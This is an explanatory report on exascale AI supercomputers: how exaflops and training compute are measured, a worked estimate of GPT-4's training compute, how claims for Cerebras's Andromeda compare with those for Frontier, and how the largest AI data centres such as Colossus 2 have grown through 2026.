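# Exascale AI supercomputers and whether training compute can keep pace with forecasts of transformative AI

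## What do exaflop, training compute and transformative AI mean?

An AI supercomputer consists of many specialised chips and a fast network that lets them work on one model together. Companies use these machines to train large AI models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. For frontier language models, the largest or most capable of their time, training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In 2022, an AI supercomputer with a speed of a few exaflops was among the largest in the world, while the largest in 2026 have peak speeds above a thousand exaflops.

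More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, so some researchers have tried to use the growth of compute to forecast when AI will reach a given level. One such level is transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. News reports use "exaflop", "training compute" and "transformative AI" more loosely than researchers do in their calculations, and a calculation that mixes two meanings of "exaflop" can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

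### Work, speed and number formats

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Computing work is measured in FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An exaflop is a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, although the name omits "per second". A petaflop is a thousandth of that and a teraflop a millionth. A machine that runs at one exaflop for a day does 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP.

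Interpreting an exaflop figure requires knowing the number format, which is how many bits each number takes up. One bit holds the sign, a few hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and the rest hold its digits. Scientific simulations usually need FP64, with 64 bits per number, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, which a chip can process far faster. FP16 has 16 bits, and FP8 has eight, enough for at most 256 different values. When NVIDIA (2022), the leading maker of AI chips, added FP8 to its H100 chip, it offered two versions. One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and the other uses five and two, which gives a wider range but less precision. Compared with FP16, FP8 halves the memory that the numbers occupy and doubles the speed. The chip still adds up the results in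 16 or 32 bits, and its software switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer to keep the model accurate.

Numerical precision has a large effect on a machine's headline speed. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, scored 1.809 exaflop/s on the June 2026 list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). On a related benchmark that allows lower-precision formats for most of the work, it reached 16.7 exaflop/s, as IT-Online reported, which is 9.2 times as fast. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place on that list, was only 3.6 times as fast on the lower-precision benchmark, because it runs on general-purpose processors.

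Peak speed, which the chips would reach if every arithmetic circuit were always busy, is also different from achieved speed. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine achieved 2.198 exaflop/s on the Linpack benchmark, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak of 2.736. That is a high share, but it is unusually easy to get close to peak speed on Linpack. On HPCG, a benchmark with the irregular memory traffic of many real simulations, LineShine reached 22 petaflop/s, one per cent of its Linpack speed.

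### One chip, several speeds

Chip makers can also count compute as dense or sparse. Dense compute counts only the operations a chip actually does. Sparse compute also includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which NVIDIA's chips can do if developers have first set part of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA advertises the H100 at 1,979 teraflop/s in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8, but a footnote in its datasheet explains that both figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense speeds are therefore about 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 and 2 × 10^15 in FP8, the values that Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* uses in its training estimates.

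Dividing 10^18 by each of these speeds gives the number of H100s in a one-exaflop machine:

| Format and way of counting | One H100, teraflop/s | H100s for a peak of one exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary circuits | 34 | about 29,400 |
| FP64, matrix circuits | 67 | about 14,900 |
| FP16, dense | about 990 | about 1,010 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | about 505 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | about 253 |

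NVIDIA used the most generous of these conventions when it launched the H100, rating a group of 256 linked chips at one exaflop of sparse FP8 compute. Reaching an exaflop in ordinary FP64 would take over a hundred times as many. Cerebras, a rival chip company, also announced its Andromeda machine as an exaflop system in 2022, but that claim is hard to judge without knowing the number format and how the operations were counted.

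Because companies run many kinds of chip, analysts often convert a fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives that world total as of January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, which comes to about 700 exaflops in dense FP16 or 1,400 in dense FP8.

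H100-equivalents are a convenient unit but not an exact one. NVIDIA's older A100 chip does 312 teraflop/s in FP16, so it equals 0.32 of an H100 in that format. It has no FP8 circuits, so it equals only 0.16 of an H100 running in FP8. A cluster of 25,000 A100s therefore equals either 7,900 or 3,900 H100s, depending on the format the H100s use. The unit also leaves out memory and networking, which can matter more than arithmetic speed. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, calculated that eight H100s generating 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second from a trillion-parameter model would use under five per cent of their peak speed if the model used all its parameters for every token. The chips would spend the rest of the time waiting for memory.

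### How to estimate training compute

The standard estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from their own memory and from one another, and because hardware failures force restarts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLOOM, an open model whose developers published their logs, achieved 150 of the A100 chip's 312 teraflop/s, or 48 per cent.

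GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual worked example. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for about 95 days, at a utilisation of about one third.

- The chips' combined peak is 25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7.8 exaflops in FP16.
- At one-third utilisation they achieve 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- Ninety-five days of 86,400 seconds make 8.2 × 10^6 seconds.
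- The product is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That agrees with the GPT-4 entry in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, as expected, since Epoch also worked from the hardware and the duration. OpenAI has confirmed none of the inputs. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) it withheld the hardware, the training compute and the model's size, citing competition and safety. The chip count and the utilisation circulate in second-hand summaries such as *GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial post that gives a training time of 90 to 100 days and a utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent. They probably go back to Patel and Wong, who write for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis and said only that their information came "from many sources".

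If those ranges are right, the total lies between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is narrow, but it depends on the leak being accurate. Epoch's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, "speculative", which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. That margin seems too wide for a model whose developer, chip type and approximate training time are fairly well established, but the second digit of 2.1 is not very reliable. The figure matters because analysts use GPT-4's training run as a unit of comparison. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month.

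When developers publish a model's design, analysts can count the operations directly instead of guessing the hardware's utilisation. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training compute is then roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, counting a token each time the model sees it. Using a more detailed count of this kind, Epoch estimates that training the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model from which today's language models descend, took 7 × 10^18 FLOP, about seven seconds of work for a machine sustaining one exaflop. When a company publishes neither hardware nor design, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. Tested on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

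All these methods count an FP8 FLOP and an FP32 FLOP equally, so a company that switches its training to a lower-precision format can report more compute from the same chips without a matching improvement in the model.

### What the total includes

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts answers or tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. GPT-4 went through pretraining and then reinforcement learning based on human feedback. Epoch's database records fine-tuning, its term for further training of a pretrained model, in a separate column, so two published compute totals for similar models may not cover the same stages. Inference means running a trained model to produce output.

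Most analysts use "training compute" to mean the compute used in a model's final training run, which leaves out experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial versions. Cottier and colleagues estimated that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For BLOOM, they calculated that about 63 per cent of the compute went into smaller models. Their range implies 2.6 to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole GPT-4 project. Counting all development compute can also change which of two models used more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 had the smaller final run but probably took more compute to develop overall.

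### Transformative AI, AGI and high-level machine intelligence

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. It specifies the effect on the world but not the abilities needed to produce it, so a collection of systems that automated scientific research but couldn't fold laundry might qualify. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential compute-based forecast for the same organisation in 2020, needed a definition that was easier to test. She asked when a program would exist that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20 to 30 per cent a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her forecast gives the date when the program would exist, and the growth could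 come years later.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term nearly always refers to a range of abilities. OpenAI's charter describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The best-known question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to pass several tests, including assembling a model car from printed instructions and holding a long conversation in which expert judges try to expose it as a machine. A system could meet OpenAI's description but fail the model car test. Even a system that passed every Metaculus test could be too expensive or too tightly regulated to have a transformative effect.

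The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Covering every task at lower cost makes this a demanding standard, but machines could meet it before anyone puts them to work.

Small changes in wording can shift forecast dates by decades. In their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and her colleagues found a forecast 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When they asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. Part of that gap must come from how people respond to questions, since it is hard to see why machines that excel at every task would need another seventy years to be able to do every occupation. A reader who compares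 one forecaster's AGI date with another's transformative-AI date therefore can't tell whether the two disagree about the pace of progress or are forecasting different milestones.

Forecasts based on compute assume a growth rate that may not hold, whichever target they use. Epoch AI examined in 2024 whether growth of about four times a year could last until 2030, which would lead to a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's. Little of that increase can come from better utilisation or longer runs. Utilisation can at most triple from GPT-4's level, and Epoch thinks developers are unlikely to let a run go on for more than a year, since better methods would overtake it. Even a year-long run at perfect utilisation would need about 6,300 exaflops, the dense FP8 speed of more than three million H100s, and at realistic utilisation it would need two or three times as many. Nearly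 all of the growth has to come from more and faster chips, so the forecasts depend on whether factories, power stations and the budgets of a few companies can sustain the assumed rate.

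## What was Cerebras's Andromeda, and was it an exaflop machine?

Andromeda was an AI supercomputer that the chip company Cerebras Systems announced on 14 November 2022. It joined 16 CS-2 computers, each built around a single chip the size of a dinner plate with 850,000 processing cores, for a total of more than 13.5 million cores. Cerebras (2022) claimed "more than 1 Exaflop of AI compute" and 120 petaflops of dense compute in FP16. The exaflop figure is for sparse compute and assumes that about nine tenths of a model's parameters are zero. By the dense figure, Andromeda reached about an eighth of an exaflop, roughly the FP16 speed of 120 H100s.

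Andromeda filled 16 racks in a commercial data centre in Santa Clara. Cerebras owned it and rented time on it to companies such as Jasper, which sold AI-written marketing copy. Some academics used it for free.

### A chip as large as a wafer

Chip makers print many copies of a design on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras prints 84 blocks of cores, wires them together across the gaps where the saw would normally cut, and keeps the whole square as one chip. The version in the CS-2, called the WSE-2 (Wafer-Scale Engine), measured 46,225 square millimetres. That was 56 times the area of the largest graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip NVIDIA sells for AI. Signals between neighbouring blocks travel less than a millimetre, while signals between GPUs have to cross circuit boards and sometimes cables.

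Memory was the other large difference. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and its arithmetic circuits can often take in data a hundred times faster than those chips supply it, according to Cerebras (2023). The WSE-2 had 40 gigabytes of fast memory spread among its cores, 48 kilobytes each, so every core could read data from its own memory at full speed.

Forty gigabytes is too little for a large model, though. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes in FP16. Cerebras therefore stored the parameters, or weights, outside the chip in a memory system named MemoryX and sent them in as needed, a method it calls weight streaming. A language model is a stack of layers, and during training MemoryX sends the chip the weights of one layer at a time. The chip multiplies them by the data it holds, discards them and goes on to the next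 layer. After the last layer, it works backwards and calculates a gradient for each weight, a number that indicates how the weight should change to reduce the model's error. The chip sends the gradients to MemoryX, which updates the weights.

When several CS-2s work together, a network called SwarmX copies the weights to all of them and adds up the gradients they send back. Each CS-2 runs the whole model on its own share of the training examples, which is called data parallelism. GPU clusters use it too, but in its plain form each GPU must hold the whole model, and large models don't fit. Engineers then have to put different layers on different GPUs or split single layers between them, which adds communication and a lot of programming. Wang (2023) of Cerebras reported in *Introducing Condor Galaxy 1* that training a model on a GPU cluster took about 38,000 lines of code on average, compared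 with 1,200 for a standard GPT on Cerebras hardware.

### Where the exaflop came from

Sean Lie, the company's chief hardware architect, had published the figures behind both speeds at a chip conference three months before the launch. Lie (2022), in *Cerebras Architecture Deep Dive*, gave each core four FP16 circuits and a clock rate of 1.1 billion cycles a second. Each circuit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the dense speed follows directly:

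- One core does 8 FLOP per cycle, or 8.8 × 10^9 FLOP/s.
- The 850,000 cores of a WSE-2 do 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 7.5 petaflops.
- Sixteen chips do 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 120 petaflops.

Lie also listed a speed of 75 petaflops per chip, with a footnote saying it assumed "10x sparsity acceleration". Sixteen chips at that speed would reach 1.2 exaflops, which fits the announcement's "more than 1 Exaflop". Both of Lie's per-chip speeds are in FP16, but some of the coverage obscured this. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras Reveals Andromeda, a 13.5 Million Core AI Supercomputer* described an exaflop of AI computing "or 120 Petaflops of 16-bit half-precision", which wrongly implies that a change of number format explains the gap.

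The sparse speed that Cerebras reports includes multiplications the chip skips. In weight streaming, each weight that arrives at a core triggers a set of multiplications, and the system never sends a weight that is zero. If nine weights in ten are zero, the chip finishes a layer in about a tenth of the time, but it still performs at most 7.5 petaflops of actual arithmetic.

The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-performance computing, noticed at the time that Cerebras claimed about an eightfold gain from sparsity where NVIDIA claimed a twofold one, and could not explain the difference. The likely reason is that NVIDIA's chips need the zeros in a regular pattern, while the WSE-2 could skip them wherever they fell. That is an advantage of the design, but it makes the speedup depend on how many zeros the model contains. Cerebras wrote that the speed could be higher with more zeros, and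 at 95 per cent the same reasoning would have given Andromeda 2.4 exaflops. The exaflop figure therefore depends partly on an assumption about the customer's model. Cerebras said it could train models with more than 90 per cent zeros to state-of-the-art accuracy, but a customer training an ordinary dense model had 120 petaflops.

### The comparison with Frontier

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had passed one exaflop earlier in 2022. Asked about Frontier, Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman said, "They're a bigger machine. We're not beating them," according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley chip startup Cerebras unveils AI supercomputer*. He added that Frontier had cost $600 million and Andromeda less than $35 million. Readers could easily conclude that Cerebras had built an exaflop machine for a seventeenth of the price, and *Built to Scale*, an article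 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the two machines' speeds comparable.

Frontier's exaflop was in FP64, which the WSE-2 could not compute at all, and it involved no skipped zeros. Because of the missing format Andromeda could not enter the TOP500 ranking, as Feldman told VentureBeat (2022). The Next Platform estimated Frontier's FP16 speed at four times its FP64 peak, which allows a fairer comparison:

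| | Andromeda | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP64 | none | 1.69 exaflops |
| Peak in FP16, dense | 0.12 exaflops | 6.76 exaflops (estimate) |
| Peak in FP16 with 90 per cent zeros | 1.2 exaflops | 6.76 exaflops (no gain from sparsity) |
| Cost | under $35 million | $600 million |
| Power | 0.5 megawatts | 21.9 megawatts |
| Cores | 13.5 million | 8.7 million |

Frontier was 56 times as fast as Andromeda in dense FP16. The Next Platform, which put Andromeda's price at just under $30 million, calculated that a teraflop of dense FP16 cost $250 on Andromeda and about $89 on Frontier. Frontier also did about 1.3 times as much dense FP16 work per watt. At its sparse speed, Andromeda cost about $31 a teraflop, less than Frontier's dense price. Core counts are a poor way to compare the two machines, since a core of Frontier's GPUs could do more than ninety times as much FP16 arithmetic as a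 Cerebras core.

Feldman's argument about programming effort was better. He told VentureBeat that code for Frontier took years to design, while Andromeda was running ten minutes after assembly with no code changes. He was a supplier describing a rival machine, but data parallelism alone is easier to program than the mix of methods that GPUs need.

### How well did it scale?

Adding chips to a cluster usually brings a less than proportional speed-up, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Cerebras advertised Andromeda as an exception, with "near-perfect linear scaling". The evidence is a table in Cerebras' *Andromeda, a 13.5 Million CoreAI Supercomputer*, which covers eight training set-ups of GPT-type models with 1.3 billion to 25 billion parameters. Each ran on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 CS-2 systems. Sixteen systems were between 14.52 and 15.87 times as fast as one, which is 91 to 99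 per cent of perfect linear scaling.

Cerebras published these measurements itself. Rick Stevens, an associate director at Argonne National Laboratory, provided outside support by reporting the figure of 15.87 for a model that read the whole COVID-19 genome at once, though his team had worked on the model with Cerebras researchers. Going from four systems to eight made the 20-billion-parameter GPT-3 variant 2.11 times as fast, although doubling the hardware should at most double the speed, so a difference of a few per cent between two models in the table is probably noise.

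Sixteen systems are also a small test. Cerebras said it could link up to 192, but Feldman told The Next Platform that the company had tried that scale only in simulators. Scaling compares Cerebras machines only with each other, so it doesn't measure the utilisation of a single CS-2, which is needed to estimate training time.

The harder comparison with GPUs used long inputs. Cerebras reported that Polaris, an Argonne cluster with about 2,000 A100 chips, ran out of memory on models of 2.5 billion and 25 billion parameters with inputs of 10,240 tokens, and that Andromeda handled both. That is a strong result for inputs of that length, but they were unusually long for 2022, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

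### How long would GPT-3 and GPT-4 have taken?

Dividing a model's training compute by Andromeda's dense speed of 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second gives the shortest possible training time. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so training it on Andromeda would take at least 29 days. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take at least five and a half years. At the one-third utilisation that outsiders attribute to OpenAI's GPT-4 run, these times become about three months and more than sixteen years. At the advertised exaflop, the shortest times would be three and a half days for GPT-3 and eight months for GPT-4.

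A cluster of 192 CS-2s, had anyone built one, would have needed at least 169 days to train GPT-4. OpenAI's 25,000 A100s had 65 times Andromeda's dense FP16 speed. Cerebras trained seven models on Andromeda and released them, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023, *Cerebras-GPT*). The largest had about a thirteenth as many parameters as GPT-3. Wang wrote that training all seven took just a few weeks. Andromeda was useful for research groups and mid-sized companies, but it was well below the scale of frontier training.

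### From training to inference

In July 2023 Cerebras and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, announced Condor Galaxy 1, a larger cluster of the same hardware, with 64 CS-2s and a claimed speed of 4 exaflops "at FP16 with sparsity". Sixty-four chips at 7.5 petaflops each make 0.48 exaflops dense, so the claim assumed that sparsity gave a gain of about 8.3 times instead of ten. Wang described a plan for nine such machines with 36 exaflops in total by the end of 2024, or about 4.3 exaflops dense. Industry Today's *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* reports that the partners had finished the first, announced the second and trained Jais, a family of bilingual models with up to 30 billion parameters.

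In March 2024 Cerebras introduced the WSE-3, a wafer chip with 900,000 cores that it described as "purpose built for training" the industry's largest models. Cerebras advertised a speed of 125 petaflops, which ServeTheHome (2026) identifies as a sparse FP16 figure. The Next Platform put the dense speed at a tenth of that and calculated that a dense exaflop would cost about $234 million on Cerebras machines and $50 million on NVIDIA's H100s. At those prices, a customer would need at least a fivefold gain from sparsity for Cerebras to compete on price. The Next Platform also reported that the machines were only for training, apart from some work for unnamed government agencies.

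Two years later Cerebras was mainly selling inference speed. GPUs spend much of their time during inference waiting for data, so the wafer's fast memory is a bigger advantage than its arithmetic. In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) launched the CS-4, a rack with three wafer chips that together read memory at 129.6 petabytes a second. The company claimed more than 4,400 tokens a second for a single user of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. Per wafer, the rack's advertised 750 petaflops is twice the WSE-3's sparse speed, so the rack's dense speed is probably nearer 75 petaflops. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the doubling to a higher clock rate and more power, since the underlying chip design hasn't changed since 2024.

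The small memory remains a drawback. A wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so keeping a trillion one-byte parameters on the chips would take 23 wafers, and adding memory to a wafer leaves less room for arithmetic circuits. Cerebras plans to stack memory on top of the wafer two generations from now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Demand also changed. SemiAnalysis wrote that it had long considered the wafer's weaknesses too hard to cover up, but changed its mind when AI companies began selling faster versions of the same models and customers paid for them. CNA reported in *Cerebras lifts annual sales forecast on strong AI-linked demand, shares surge* (2026) that OpenAI had agreed to buy $20 billion of computing power from Cerebras over several years. Cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million of Cerebras's $210.8 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 67 per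 cent, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026). Hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of inference, since cloud customers can train models and buyers of hardware can run them, but Cerebras attributed the growth to demand for fast inference.

Cerebras has contracted data centres with 700 megawatts of power for delivery by the end of 2027, 1,400 times what Andromeda drew, but it is still short of capacity. Feldman told analysts in November 2026 that the company could not yet support a broad launch of Ultrafast, the faster service OpenAI had previewed for its GPT-5.6 Sol model (CNA, *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*, 2026).

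## How large are AI supercomputers now, and how fast have they grown?

The largest known AI supercomputer is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI). Epoch AI puts its computing power at 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. Summit, the government machine that was the largest in 2019, had about 3,500. The record has grown about 420-fold in under eight years, or slightly more than twofold a year. Published growth rates are higher, at 2.5 and 3.3 times a year, because they cover different machines and periods.

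### The leading machines from 2019 to 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, based the figure of 2.5 on a dataset of 501 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They could not rely on the TOP500 list, because cloud companies rarely enter it and it ranks machines by FP64 speed. Instead they ran web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They found more systems in company announcements and records of the machines used to train notable models. They included a system if it was on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and had at least one per cent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

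The growth rates were fitted to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first ran, using dense peak speed in FP16. The projection in the last column applies the same rates to Colossus, the first of SpaceXAI's two Memphis machines.

| | Growth per year | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, dense FP16 | 2.5x | 3.5 exaflops | 198 exaflops | 20,000 exaflops |
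| Number of AI chips | 1.6x | 27,648 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x | 125 teraflop/s | 990 teraflop/s | 10,000 teraflop/s |
| Power | 2.0x | 13 MW | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9x | $200 million | $7 billion | $200 billion |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the growth in speed. Cost and power grew more slowly than speed because each new generation of chips did more computation per dollar and per watt.

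From Summit to Colossus, the record speed rose 57-fold, or by a factor of 1.9 per year. The fitted rate is higher because it follows the ten fastest systems, and because Summit was well above the trend line at the start. The record also moved in jumps. Frontier led in both June 2022 and June 2023, a Meta cluster of 24,576 chips was 1.7 times as fast as Frontier in June 2024, and nine months later Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's cluster. The record's growth rate therefore depends heavily on the start and end dates, and the top-ten rate is the steadier measure.

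Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Google uses its own TPU chips and publishes little about where it has installed them. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the computing power of 80,000 H100s by August 2024, over three times that of the Meta cluster that led Pilz and colleagues' table two months earlier. Missing machines of that size could change any ranking in the dataset. They affect the growth rates less, provided that computing power grew about as fast among the missing machines as among the known ones.

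The change in ownership is also probably too large for gaps in coverage to explain. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The true shift may be larger, because companies are less open about their systems than governments are. The fastest company machines grew 2.7 times a year and the fastest public ones 1.9 times. By March 2025 El Capitan, the fastest public system, was 22 per cent as fast as Colossus and had cost $600 million, less than a tenth as much as Colossus. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to company ownership to the commercial success of models such as GPT-3, which brought in money for larger machines. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 per cent.

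The machine projected for June 2030 would draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors generate, and its buildings would add about $90 billion to the hardware cost. The researchers thought chip factories and company budgets could probably support it, but expected power to be the main obstacle.

So far the projection has been too low. For June 2026, it put the largest machine at 300,000 chips, 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 MW. By then Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips, with the speed of 1.1 million H100s, and its computing hardware needed 946 MW, excluding cooling. That is roughly the size projected for June 2027. Pilz and colleagues had noted that using the growth rates of company machines alone would give higher numbers. The record would need to only slightly more than double each year from its late-2026 level to reach the 20 million H100-equivalents projected for June 2030.

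### The single-site record since August 2024

Epoch AI tracks the largest sites individually, using satellite images, building permits and company filings. Where a company has not disclosed its chips, analysts estimate the site's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible on site, then its computing power from the efficiency of the chips the owner usually buys. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the record computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

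The table shows the steps in that record. Figures for the planned sites come from the June series, except where later editions changed them.

| Date | Site (owner) | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | observed |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 | observed |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | observed |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | observed |
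| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | observed |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | observed |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 690,000 | observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | observed |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | observed |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.475 million | observed |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.8 million | planned |
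| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | planned |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids (probably Meta) | 3.5 million, later cut to 2.25 million | planned |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | planned |

Even the "observed" figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI expects the true capacity of a record site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its figure about 80 per cent of the time. To test the trend, the analysts randomly altered the data within such margins and refitted it a thousand times. Ninety per cent of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

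That range is too wide to establish that growth has sped up since the earlier study. Part of the difference between 2.5 and 3.3 also comes from differences in method. When Pilz and colleagues looked only at company machines and measured each chip in its fastest 32-, 16- or 8-bit format, which is closer to Epoch AI's method, they found growth of 3.0 times a year.

Colossus 2 is among the better documented sites because SpaceX disclosed its chip numbers in a stock market filing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), crews began clearing the land in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October, another 110,000 by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. In under 16 months, the company had built more than a million H100-equivalents of computing capacity. To get electricity quickly, it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

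Even at this speed, construction takes long enough that analysts can see a new record coming. Any site opening in early 2027 was already being built in mid-2026, so Epoch AI could review the known candidates. In June 2026 it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Prometheus and Abilene, the Texas site where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, were due to level off at about a million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would reach about 900,000 in early 2027. Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would be large enough to set a clear new record, but not before October 2027.

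Colossus 2 has since filled part of the gap. In August, Epoch AI projected that a third building would raise it to 1.8 million in February 2027, and the newer estimate of 1.475 million suggests that about half of that expansion is already running. That estimate is very close to the fitted trend, which passes 1.4 million in late November 2026. The trend reaches about 2.9 million in July 2027 and 5.3 million in January 2028, well above the known plans for those dates.

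Epoch AI expected the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, once Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were complete. That now looks optimistic. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut the projected size of Cedar Rapids by 39 per cent, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Some construction dates have also slipped. New Carlisle reached 820,000 in October 2026 instead of June, and Prometheus, due to reach a million in October, was still at 770,000 in the latest edition. Abilene reached its million at the start of November, as planned.

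Power has grown more slowly than computing speed at these sites too. The record for power doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest planned site by power is Fairwater Wisconsin, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists at 2,263 MW in 2028. Pilz and colleagues had projected 2 GW for June 2028, so their extrapolation for power is consistent with the building plans.

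### Colossus 2 in exaflops

Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents for these sites on dense FP8 speed. Colossus 2 had 1.112 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, or about 2,200 exaflops in FP8 and 1,100 in FP16. The FP16 figure equals the dense speed of about 9,000 Andromedas. Even if each one delivered the single exaflop that Cerebras advertised, matching Colossus 2 would take about 1,100 Andromedas.

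Using the newer figure of 1.475 million H100 equivalents, Colossus 2 has a peak of about 2,900 exaflops in FP8 and 1,460 in FP16. The FP16 peak is about 12,000 times that of Andromeda.

### China's largest known sites

The largest Chinese site in the June series was Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That is nine per cent of Colossus 2's current capacity and slightly more than Colossus 1 had when it opened in September 2024. On this evidence, the largest known Chinese site is about two years behind the largest American one.

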